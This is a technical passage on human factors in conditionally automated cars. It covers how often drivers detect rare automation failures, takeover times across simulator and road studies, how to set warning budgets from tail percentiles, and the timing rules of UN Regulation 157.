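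The simplest way to correct recognition rates for rare failures is to apply the drop in hit rate that search experiments find when targets are rare. Subtracting percentage points could give a hit rate below zero, so it is better to convert hit rates to z values, subtract the drop in z, and convert back. Suppose a simulator test in which half of all encounters are failures gives a hit rate of 90%. The last column shows the hit rate each comparison would then imply for rare failures.

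| Comparison | Hits, common targets | Hits, rare targets | Adjusted from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff, with corrections (50% and 2%) | 96% | 90% | 79% |
| Mammogram readers (common and clinical rates) | 88% | 70% | 74% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, without corrections (50% and 2%) | 90% | 69% | 69% |
| Wolfe and colleagues (50% and 1%) | 93% | 70% | 63% |
| Mitroff and Biggs (above 1% and below 0.15%) | 92% | 27% | 23% |

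The first four rows, which range from 63% to 79%, are the right comparison for automation that fails in roughly one encounter in 50 or 100. An assessor whose own test had failures in 2% of encounters shouldn't apply them, because that test already includes most of this drop.

A good automated car is well outside that range. If the driver in the opening example meets slower traffic ten times an hour, one failure in 180 hours is one in 1,800 encounters, or about 0.06%. Caruso and colleagues found that most studies used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. The game is the only comparison in the table with a rate as low as 0.06%, and it used still images and untrained players who had nothing at stake.

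Signal detection theory offers a partial check. It specifies the best criterion for someone who knows how rare failures are:

c = ln[(1 − p)/(p × m)] / d′

Here p is the share of events that are failures, m is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c). With misses 100 times worse than false alarms, the formula gives these hit rates:

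| Failures | Hit rate for a subtle failure (d′ = 2.93) | Hit rate for an obvious failure (d′ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 events | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19% | 87% |

People usually adjust their criterion less than the formula recommends, and a failing machine often gives more evidence as time passes, so these are not predictions. But the formula shows that a perfectly attentive monitor can be right to ignore most subtle signs of a very rare failure. It also shows that rarity reduces detection much less when the failure is obvious, as it also does in the road clips. An assessor should therefore adjust the estimates for subtle and obvious failures separately instead of applying one correction to the average.

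Planted failures complicate the estimate because people may get better only at finding what the tester plants. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added searches with known targets and feedback to a task with rare targets. Detection improved, but the benefit for a given target depended on how often it had appeared in the added searches. People had learned to look for its features, and their criterion for reporting a target did not change. A test driver who has met twenty planted stopped cars may therefore be well prepared for another one but poorly prepared for a lane closure that the automation misses.

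A surprise test is more trustworthy than any of these corrections. Each participant should use the automation for as long as practical, preferably for weeks on ordinary roads, and then meet one unannounced failure in a simulator or on a track. Testing 100 people this way would estimate the detection rate to within about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the assessor counts crashes, as Victor and colleagues did, the result also reflects whether people resumed control in time and responded correctly, so the assessor shouldn't multiply it by separate estimates for those steps.

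Without such a test, the assessor should use a range in later calculations. For the driver in the example, suppose gaze recordings show a 90% chance of looking in time. Multiplying that by 63% to 79% gives a 57% to 71% chance of noticing the failure, while using the figure from the game instead gives 21%. The 57% to 71% range assumes that detection stops getting worse once failures are rarer than about one in a hundred, which nobody has shown. A safety case for a car that fails once in six months should still hold if the driver notices only one failure in five.

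## Estimating how long a person needs to resume control

Noticing a problem helps only if there is still time to act on it. In a conditionally automated car, takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. In that time, a driver who was reading a magazine has to recognise the tone, look up at the road, put the magazine down, return hands and feet to the controls, work out what is happening, and choose between braking and changing lanes.

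The steps in taking over overlap, so adding up separate measurements of each would overstate the total time. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance* (Jarosch, Gold and colleagues) describes a study by Claus Marberger and colleagues in which some people played Tetris on a mounted tablet and others listened to an audiobook. After the request to take over, the players first looked at the road about 2 seconds later than the listeners, but the two groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel or switched off the automation.

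A serious delay can arise at any step. In one experiment in the same review, people busy with a visual task sometimes failed to notice a purely visual alert, and the time within which 95% of them responded rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. Moving the body can also be slow. Marberger's participants took 5.1 seconds on average to take over when they had to search a bag on the back seat, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds when they didn't have to turn round.

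### A typical experiment

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) used a method in *“Take over!”* that many later studies resemble. Thirty-two BMW employees, averaging about 28 years old, sat in a moving simulator while the automation drove at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They did a visual search task on a tablet, which half of them held and half used in the centre console. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it issued a request.

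After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in the participants' lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon appeared. Half of the participants had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and the other half had 7.

The researchers counted an input as deliberate once the driver had turned the wheel 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way. With 5 seconds available, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. With 7 seconds, these averages rose to 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. Holding the tablet made no significant difference, but the analysis included only 28 people, too few to rule out an effect.

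### What counts as resuming control

The standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, point out that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, such as with hands on the wheel. Others measure until the driver's first deliberate input, which they usually identify using Gold's thresholds.

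The first method gives shorter times. In an emergency scenario that Jarosch and colleagues describe, people who had been texting on a mounted device had their hands on the wheel after 1.33 seconds, and those who had been holding the device after 1.78 seconds. At that point they still had to decide what to do. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time to get physically ready barely changes between situations. Researchers who measure only this time could therefore conclude that a complicated traffic scene doesn't slow drivers down.

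The start of the interval can also be ambiguous. If an obstacle comes into view three seconds before the request, some people will respond to the obstacle instead of the request. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies with this problem from their meta-analysis.

The choice of which people to count can change the result even more. Gold's experiment included a comparison group who drove by hand and got no warning. One of the five people in the 5-second version began to change lanes 3.7 seconds before the crash came into view. The group's average response time was 0.24 seconds with this person included and 1.23 seconds without them. More commonly, researchers leave out people who never respond, which makes the average too low. An assessor who compares two published takeover times should check when each study started and stopped timing, and how it counted the people who didn't take over.

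### Takeovers without time pressure

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied non-urgent takeovers. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a side task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The median was 4.6 seconds with no side task and 6.1 seconds while reading a magazine, according to Jarosch and colleagues. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average.

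The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a larger British study, found a similar range. Its 97 participants each made eight takeovers in simulators at University College London or Loughborough University. Between takeovers, the automation drove for two to four minutes while they watched a film, played Tetris on a phone, read, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. The experimenters asked them to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" and allowed up to 30 seconds.

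People with no side task took 3.1 to 3.6 seconds on average to resume control, depending on the site and the traffic situation. Those playing on a handheld phone took 4.6 seconds in London and 5.3 seconds at Loughborough. Individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. A few people with no side task took as long as 15 seconds, perhaps because they were checking the road first.

The two sites also stopped the clock at different points, London when the driver used the wheel or pedals and Loughborough when the driver said "Ready to drive". The Loughborough averages were longer for every activity, by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The different stopping points may explain this, but only 24 people took part at Loughborough and the overall difference between the sites was not statistically significant.

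Some people took over quickly because they skipped a step, while more careful people had longer takeover times. In London, only 12% of those playing a game on the phone fully stopped it and put the phone away before they began driving. Some puzzle solvers started driving with the pen still in their hand, while others put the cap back on first.

### What 129 studies found

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown. Individual times must have varied even more, because each of these figures is a group average.

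To find out what causes the differences, the researchers compared conditions within the same study. The table gives the average change in mean takeover time for each comparison.

| Comparison | Change | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Handheld device, compared with none | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no side task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
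| Traffic, compared with an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Request that people could anticipate, compared with one they couldn't | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual-only alert | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

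The results based on five or fewer studies are much less certain. Even if all five studies find an effect in the same direction, the statistical test used here gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model to all 520 averages, which is useful for making predictions. Its baseline is a driver who is using conditional automation and looking at a mounted screen. An audible request gives them no more than 8 seconds to avoid a collision, and they don't have to consider other traffic. The predicted mean for this driver is 2.15 seconds. Since the model works with logarithms, each change in the situation multiplies the time. These multipliers follow from its coefficients:

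| Change from the baseline | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| The driver is holding a device | 1.26 |
| The time budget is between 8 and 15 seconds | 1.28 |
| The time budget is 15 seconds or more, or no collision is in prospect | 1.59 |
| The driver has to take account of other road users | 1.20 |
| The request makes no sound | 1.24 |
| The request includes vibration | 0.84 |
| The driver has no visual task | 0.91 |
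| The car has partial automation | 0.75 |

The model predicts that a driver holding a phone who gets an unhurried request on a quiet road will take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59 ≈ 4.3 seconds on average, or 5.2 seconds if other traffic matters. For a driver with no side task, it predicts about 3.1 seconds. The Department for Transport's later simulator experiment found 4.6 to 5.3 seconds with a handheld phone and 3.1 to 3.6 seconds with no side task, so the model predicted the new results quite well.

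Jarosch and colleagues observed that handheld devices seem to cause longer delays when the situation is less urgent, and the multipliers also help explain why. In the model, holding a device adds about 0.6 seconds in an emergency and 0.9 seconds when there is plenty of time. The multiplier for partial automation is less reassuring than it looks because it excludes drivers who never notice that the car has failed, and who therefore have no takeover time to average.

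A side task delays drivers less when it leaves their hands and eyes free. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues in which younger drivers with no side task took 2.58 seconds to resume control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added no more than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Older drivers' times were similar.

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (*When Context Dominates*, 2026) likewise found that the type of hazard affected takeovers more than a conversation or a memory task did. Drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable when a pedestrian appeared than when there was a crash ahead. A pedestrian may keep moving, so the driver has to predict where the pedestrian will go. Both experiments are compatible with the result for handheld devices, which drivers have to put down before they can steer properly.

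### Why people take longer when they have more time

People take longer to resume control when they are given a longer warning. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Heikki Summala drew in research on ordinary braking, between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they are motivated to. A driver with plenty of time can check the mirrors, adjust the seat and finish a sentence before taking over, but one about to hit a stopped car brakes before doing any of these.

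Gold's experiment supports this explanation because both groups faced the same crash and heard the same tone. With two more seconds available, people braked about 1.0 second later and steered about 1.4 seconds later. In Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies, average takeover times also rose with the time budget. They were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers under no time pressure take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than those who have to hurry.

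Motivation may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people process information more slowly on average, but they may take over sooner than they need to because they drive more cautiously, or they may become less absorbed in side tasks.

Drivers who resume control in 6 seconds in a relaxed test may be able to do it faster, and drivers who do it in 2 seconds in an emergency may not have had time to understand the situation. To measure how quickly people can take over, an assessor should test several time budgets and look for the point where shortening the budget no longer makes people faster. Each budget needs a separate group, because people are about a second faster at their second takeover. The assessor must also count everyone who fails to respond, or performance at the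 shortest budgets will look better than it was.

### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a road. But they also know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to happen. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, which gave many of them practice that a car owner wouldn't have.

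De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, argue that most of this research bears little resemblance to real automated driving, and that researchers could have predicted its results from twentieth-century studies. This is partly self-criticism, since de Winter worked on the meta-analysis and Stanton on the study of unhurried takeovers. According to Visual Expert, a human factors website, one of their main objections is that the sessions are too short for people to become bored or tired, or to develop much trust in the automation.

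Drivers seem at first to take over much faster on public roads than in simulators. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed takeovers by test drivers in California between 2014 and 2017. Liang and colleagues report that this data set covers 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the meta-analysis, and take the gap as a sign that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

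But the drivers and their jobs were different too. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) examined the first year of these records in *Autonomous Vehicles*. Google's and Mercedes-Benz's drivers both took an average of about 0.83 seconds to respond to system failures. Google's drivers had formal training that included driving in simulated rain and other hazards. Test drivers were constantly alert, watching the road rather than reading a magazine, and were told to take control as often as they felt necessary. Nearly all of these takeovers happened on city streets.

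The times in the California records start when the driver received an alert, so they don't include the time taken to notice an unannounced failure. The companies also measured their own drivers, and some reported only that a time was under one second. Dixit and colleagues note that 0.83 seconds is almost the same as the 0.82 seconds that an earlier study found for braking in a test car. In that study, people took about 0.27 seconds longer in their own cars.

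Training and already watching the road seem more likely to explain the test drivers' speed than frequent practice. Mercedes' drivers had constant practice because their cars disengaged about once a mile, but Google's drivers were just as fast even though their cars disengaged only about once every 900 miles. Even these test drivers responded more slowly as the cars covered more miles. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust, though the kinds of failure may also have changed as the software improved.

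Marberger's experiment allows a fairer comparison because it put people in a real car on real roads. A hidden driver controlled the car, but participants experienced it as automated. They took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation when holding a magazine and 3.5 seconds when playing Tetris on a mounted screen. These times are close to those from simulator studies of unhurried takeovers. The meta-analysis, which grouped real cars with the more realistic simulators, also found no significant difference between that group and basic simulators. The large gap between the California records and the simulator studies is therefore probably due more to differences in the drivers and what they were doing than to simulation itself.

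For a professional test driver who is watching the road, a starting estimate could be about 1 second to take over after an alert. That would be far too short for a member of the public with a phone in hand.

### Long drives, drowsiness and sleep

Takeover times after hours of automated driving are harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues could not include the length of the drive or the driver's drowsiness in their model, because many papers didn't report them. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) varied how long the automation ran before it failed, and their 40 drivers did not get steadily worse as that time increased. But the study also split the drivers among three age groups and two speeds, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

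Monotony can make a driver tired even when the car does most of the driving, and a side task may help prevent this. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people on a phone call braked sooner in an emergency than people with nothing to do. A side task might therefore speed up a driver's response after a long, dull drive but slow it at the beginning, when the same driver is still alert.

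The meta-analysis figure most relevant to drowsiness is the 1.19 seconds that closed eyes added to takeover time, which comes from five or fewer studies. But someone resting with their eyes closed may still be awake and listening. A sleeping driver first has to wake up, and people are often slow and confused for several minutes afterward (sleep inertia). An assessor should therefore treat 1.19 seconds as the minimum delay to add for someone who was asleep.

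Adding a few seconds to the average would also hide the main danger, which is that a sleeping driver may not wake in time. If that happens to one driver in 200, the system fails in 0.5% of takeovers, however quickly the others respond. It is better to estimate the chance of sleep separately, and to count a sleeping driver as unavailable until tests show otherwise.

### Making an estimate for a particular job

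Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a takeover time that would suit every situation. They favour predicting the time for each driver and situation. An assessor can use the multipliers above to make a first estimate for a group.

For a driver holding a phone in traffic in a conditionally automated car, the model predicts a takeover time of 5.2 seconds for an unhurried request and 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.3 seconds for an emergency. Both figures are partly based on participants who had practised taking over. If each person in an experiment made four takeovers and was one second slower on the first than on the others, the average would be 0.75 seconds shorter than the first takeover. Adding this difference gives first-takeover estimates of about 6 seconds for an unhurried request and 4 seconds for an emergency.

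These are averages, and many drivers will need longer. In the Department for Transport's experiment, individual times for drivers using a handheld phone had a standard deviation of more than 3 seconds. The assessor should then test the estimate on people who have never taken over from the system. Each person should use the system for at least an hour with a phone in hand, then receive one unexpected request to take over. Recording when they look up, when their hands reach the wheel and when they first brake or steer would show which step causes the longest delays.

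## Setting the warning time and checking what people do with it

The warning time has to cover slow drivers as well as average ones, and it has to leave room for the braking or steering that follows the first touch of the controls. If drivers take 3 seconds on average to resume control, a warning of 3 or even 4 seconds would be too short for many of them.

### Why an average is not enough

Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but some take far longer, and Liang and colleagues found this lopsided pattern in study after study. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, has roughly the right shape. If the times have mean m and standard deviation s, the time within which a proportion p of drivers respond is

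T(p) = exp(μ + σ × z(p)), where σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

As before, z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If the mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5, then σ is about 0.47 and μ is about 0.99. Half of drivers respond within 2.7 seconds, but 41% need more than 3. The 99th percentile is about 8.1 seconds, and the 99.9th is about 11.6, nearly four times the mean.

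The last figure depends heavily on the choice of distribution. All four distributions in the table have the same mean and standard deviation.

| Assumed distribution | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.5 s | 6.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Gamma | 5.8 s | 7.5 s | 9.8 s |
| Lognormal | 5.8 s | 8.1 s | 11.6 s |
| Log-logistic | 5.5 s | 8.3 s | 14.4 s |

The distributions give nearly the same time for the slowest driver in 20 but differ by almost 7 seconds for the slowest in 1,000. An experiment with 50 drivers can't show which is right, because it will probably include nobody from the slowest 1%.

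None of these distributions includes people who never respond, such as sleeping drivers. If they make up 0.5% of the total, the designer in the lognormal example would need 9.1 seconds instead of 8.1 for 99% of all drivers to respond in time. No warning time would be long enough to meet a target of 99.9%, so the car would have to handle the situation without the driver.

### Measuring what happens after the first input

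Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes or steers deliberately. At that moment the driver may be steering into an occupied lane, or braking without having seen the obstacle. Researchers use several measures to judge what follows:

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Whether the takeover failed outright | Small experiments produce too few to compare |
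| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting something | Hard braking improves it but endangers traffic behind |
| Lane deviation | How steadily the driver steers | A deliberate lane change also increases it |
| Maximum acceleration, forwards or sideways | How abruptly the driver acts | An abrupt swerve is sometimes the right response |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of how well a takeover went and found no accepted standard. They say this can lead studies to opposite conclusions. An assessor should therefore choose the measures before the test and report several of them.

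Stabilisation time is how long a driver takes to return to steady driving. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied it in a simulator whose automation switched off either at regular intervals or when drivers had been looking away from the road. Drivers steered more steadily after the predictable handovers, but in both cases they took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane.

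Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found a much shorter time. They analysed 704 takeovers by 58 drivers, who played a puzzle game on a phone while a simulated car drove through a city. Five seconds before the automation became unavailable, the car asked them to take over. Steering settled about 8 seconds after the takeover and speed after 8 to 10 seconds. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing when the analysis ended.

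The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gruden and colleagues counted a measure as settled once it no longer differed significantly from later periods, and the last period began only 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not have detected an improvement that continued for another half minute. Their drivers also had plenty of practice, having taken over 8 or 16 times each. On the other hand, some of the early steering was probably deliberate, since the takeovers included a lane change and a parking manoeuvre.

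Drivers' own judgments fall between these figures. Gruden and colleagues describe three experiments in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully in control. This took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. Gruden and colleagues also describe an experiment in which, for over five minutes, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane.

Gruden and colleagues recommend a warning time at least about as long as takeover time and stabilisation time combined. For a 3-second takeover, that would be 11 to 13 seconds based on their own results and around 40 seconds based on Merat's. This makes sense for a planned handover at a motorway exit or before a narrow work zone, where the driver needs to steer well straight away. It is stricter than necessary when braking is enough to avoid a crash, because a driver can brake in time before their steering has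 stabilised.

### What the driver understands

A driver who has just looked up from a phone may see a car in the next lane without realising that it is about to pull in front. Situation awareness means knowing what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Drivers can put their hands on the wheel before they have any situation awareness.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested how situation awareness relates to the speed and quality of takeovers. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times, with varying traffic and memory tasks. They always had 7 seconds to change lanes around a collision. The researchers combined eye tracking with the drivers' ratings and used machine learning to predict how each takeover would go.

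Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in more reflexive actions. But takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, which is the driver's ability minus the demands of the task. A driver who understands the scene well may therefore still take over poorly if the task is too demanding.

The experiment probably understates the importance of situation awareness for quality. Every request came 30 to 60 seconds into a session and called for the same manoeuvre, so after the first few, drivers knew what to do before they looked. Hindsight could also have biased the ratings, because drivers gave them after each takeover, and someone who had nearly crashed might report having had little spare capacity.

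The need to predict may also explain why drivers in the experiment by Azimi and colleagues responded less steadily to a pedestrian than to a stationary crash. This is an inference, because the experiment measured workload, brain activity and bodily arousal rather than situation awareness. The result still gives designers a reason to test the time budget with moving hazards, since a budget that works for a stopped car may be too short for a child walking towards the road.

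### Out-of-the-loop performance and lost skill

People can begin to lose their understanding of a situation well before they are asked to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices. They varied how much of the decision the program handled, and then made it fail. People who had relied on more automation took longer to decide for themselves. They had noticed about as much information as the others but understood it less well.

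Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. Their task was choosing routes, not avoiding a crash, so the size of the delay doesn't transfer to driving. Their explanation matters more, because it means a driver who is watching the road may still need time to understand what is happening.

More warning can help a driver understand the situation, but it can't restore a skill that has faded over months or years. The best evidence on fading skills comes from pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft mostly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual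 flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found a greater decline in hand-flying skill itself in *Flying the Needles*. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The larger sample makes this result hard to dismiss, although long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly.

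According to both studies, backup operators can lose important skills without practice, and Casner's results suggest that testing only steering and braking would miss part of the loss. The risk is greater for a professional who supervises automated vehicles all day than for a motorist who still often drives by hand. Whatever the time budget, the professional needs regular practice at driving by hand and at deciding what to do in unusual situations.

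### Whether more time always helps

Weaver and DeLucia (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments from 48 articles and found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets made takeovers worse. Side tasks made takeovers worse, particularly when they used the same resources as driving, such as reading, which occupies the eyes. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no difference.

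Liang and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that time budgets have a significant effect, but its own conclusion is weaker. Budgets may still matter despite the weak evidence, because many experiments compare budgets only 2 to 4 seconds apart, and drivers respond to a shorter one by hurrying, which hides part of the harm. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had 5 seconds instead of 7 generally responded sooner but worse.

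Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. Outcomes are poor when the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, improve as it grows, level off, and then slowly worsen when it is needlessly long. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visibly wrong may take it for a false alarm, or may get used to putting requests off.

The rising side of this curve is well founded. A driver who needs 5 seconds can't respond in 3, and several experiments found that drivers took over better when they had more time. The levelling off also has some support. One study in the review tested time budgets of 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds and concluded that 10 seconds was enough.

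The curve's falling side is much less certain. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high even when the budget is too long, and attribute the decline mainly to inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver. Whether the curve falls therefore depends on how much weight an assessor gives to comfort. Preferences also differ, and older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review presents the curve as a qualitative proposal and describes the experiments needed to measure it.

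The review's other main suggestion is to adapt the budget to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds over ten studies. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

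That ratio reflects what the experimenters chose to test. The review lists eleven studies that recommended a time budget, and eight of them recommended the longest budget they tested, or a longer one. A study that compares 4 seconds with 7 and recommends 7 has not shown that 10 would be worse. The 6-second average is therefore better evidence that short budgets are inadequate than that 6 seconds is enough. Almost none of these studies could have found the falling side of the inverted U, where a longer budget is worse.

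Adapting the budget is still sensible. A car that detects a phone in the driver's hand could make a planned request earlier. It can't do this for an obstacle it has only just detected. In that case it can only slow down to give the driver more time.

### What Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers conditionally automated cars that keep their lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its term for a takeover request is a transition demand. The regulation contains no single time budget. It requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and then sets different rules for different causes:

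| Reason for the request | When the car must make it |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings | As soon as the car detects it |
| Failure that stops the system meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it shouldn't stop unless the situation requires it. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began.

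In that manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which is its own lane if it can't change lanes. Manufacturers may offer the system above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

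These figures imply a fairly long warning for planned events. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and then needs about 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, it must make the request at least 524 metres before the event. At 60 km/h the distance is about 200 metres.

In the lognormal example, about 1 driver in 370 would not have responded after 10 seconds. Drivers with a phone in hand are slower. The earlier estimate for their unhurried takeovers in traffic was a mean of about 6 seconds, with a standard deviation of at least 3 seconds. Taking 3 seconds, both values are double those in the example, which doubles every percentile, so about 9% of these drivers would need more than 10 seconds. Many of them could probably respond faster once the request became more insistent, but it would be unsafe to assume that all of them would.

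Under Regulation 157, a driver who responds late will usually face an unwanted stop rather than a crash. The car must stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself and carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. Drivers in Gold's experiment had to avoid a crash themselves within 5 or 7 seconds. Most takeover experiments resemble Gold's, so they test drivers in an emergency that the regulation largely leaves to the car. These experiments are still relevant when the car fails to detect an obstacle, but the car may then also fail to issue a takeover request.

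An unwanted stop is also risky, as the crash into the stopped Honda in San Antonio shows. If a manufacturer expects many drivers not to take over within 10 seconds, it should count the resulting stops as a hazard to other traffic.

The 10 seconds are not guaranteed either, because the car may begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre at once after a severe failure of the vehicle or the automated system. The car may also no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, so the driver may have less time to take over when the car is also less able to help.

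Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel during a request ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. A driver could pass that check by looking at the road before they understand the situation. A driver who holds the wheel and steers or brakes hard enough can override the system without the check. After the handover, the car is allowed to reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking must stay available. Both could help during the first unsteady seconds.

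These timings come from the version that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four supplements proposed since then, whose topics include data recording, electromagnetic interference, restarting the engine and the roads on which cars may change lanes. GlobalAutoRegs also lists another supplement, put forward for a vote in June 2026 as part of a package of amendments to several vehicle regulations.

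UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted broader rules for automated driving that same month. They take effect in January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The UN regulation among them will be number 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* says the drafts rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. A manufacturer that depends on drivers to take over would then need good evidence for its choice of warning time, since passing a standard test would not be enough to justify it.

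### Choosing a budget

A designer can set a budget in the following order.

1. Write down what the driver must do, by when, and what the car will do if nobody responds. Decide how often a late response is acceptable. One in 100 may be tolerable if the car then stops safely on the hard shoulder, but not if it crashes.
2. Measure first-time takeovers with the test described earlier, using the most absorbing side task the car allows, and record the share of people who never respond.
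3. Find the percentile that matches the acceptable rate, using several plausible distributions if the data don't reach that far. Showing directly that fewer than 1 driver in 100 is late takes about 300 drivers with no late responses, at 95% confidence. For 1 in 1,000 it takes about 3,000.
4. Add time for the manoeuvre. Where possible, measure the whole interval from the request until the car is safe, because adding a slow takeover to a slow manoeuvre can overstate what any one driver needs.
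5. Multiply the budget by the car's speed and compare the result with the distance at which the car can detect the problem. If the distance is too short, the car must slow down, stop by itself or avoid those conditions.
6. Test the chosen budget against a shorter and a much longer one, with separate groups of drivers. Compare collisions, near misses and steering, and check whether people with the longest warning start to ignore it or put off responding.

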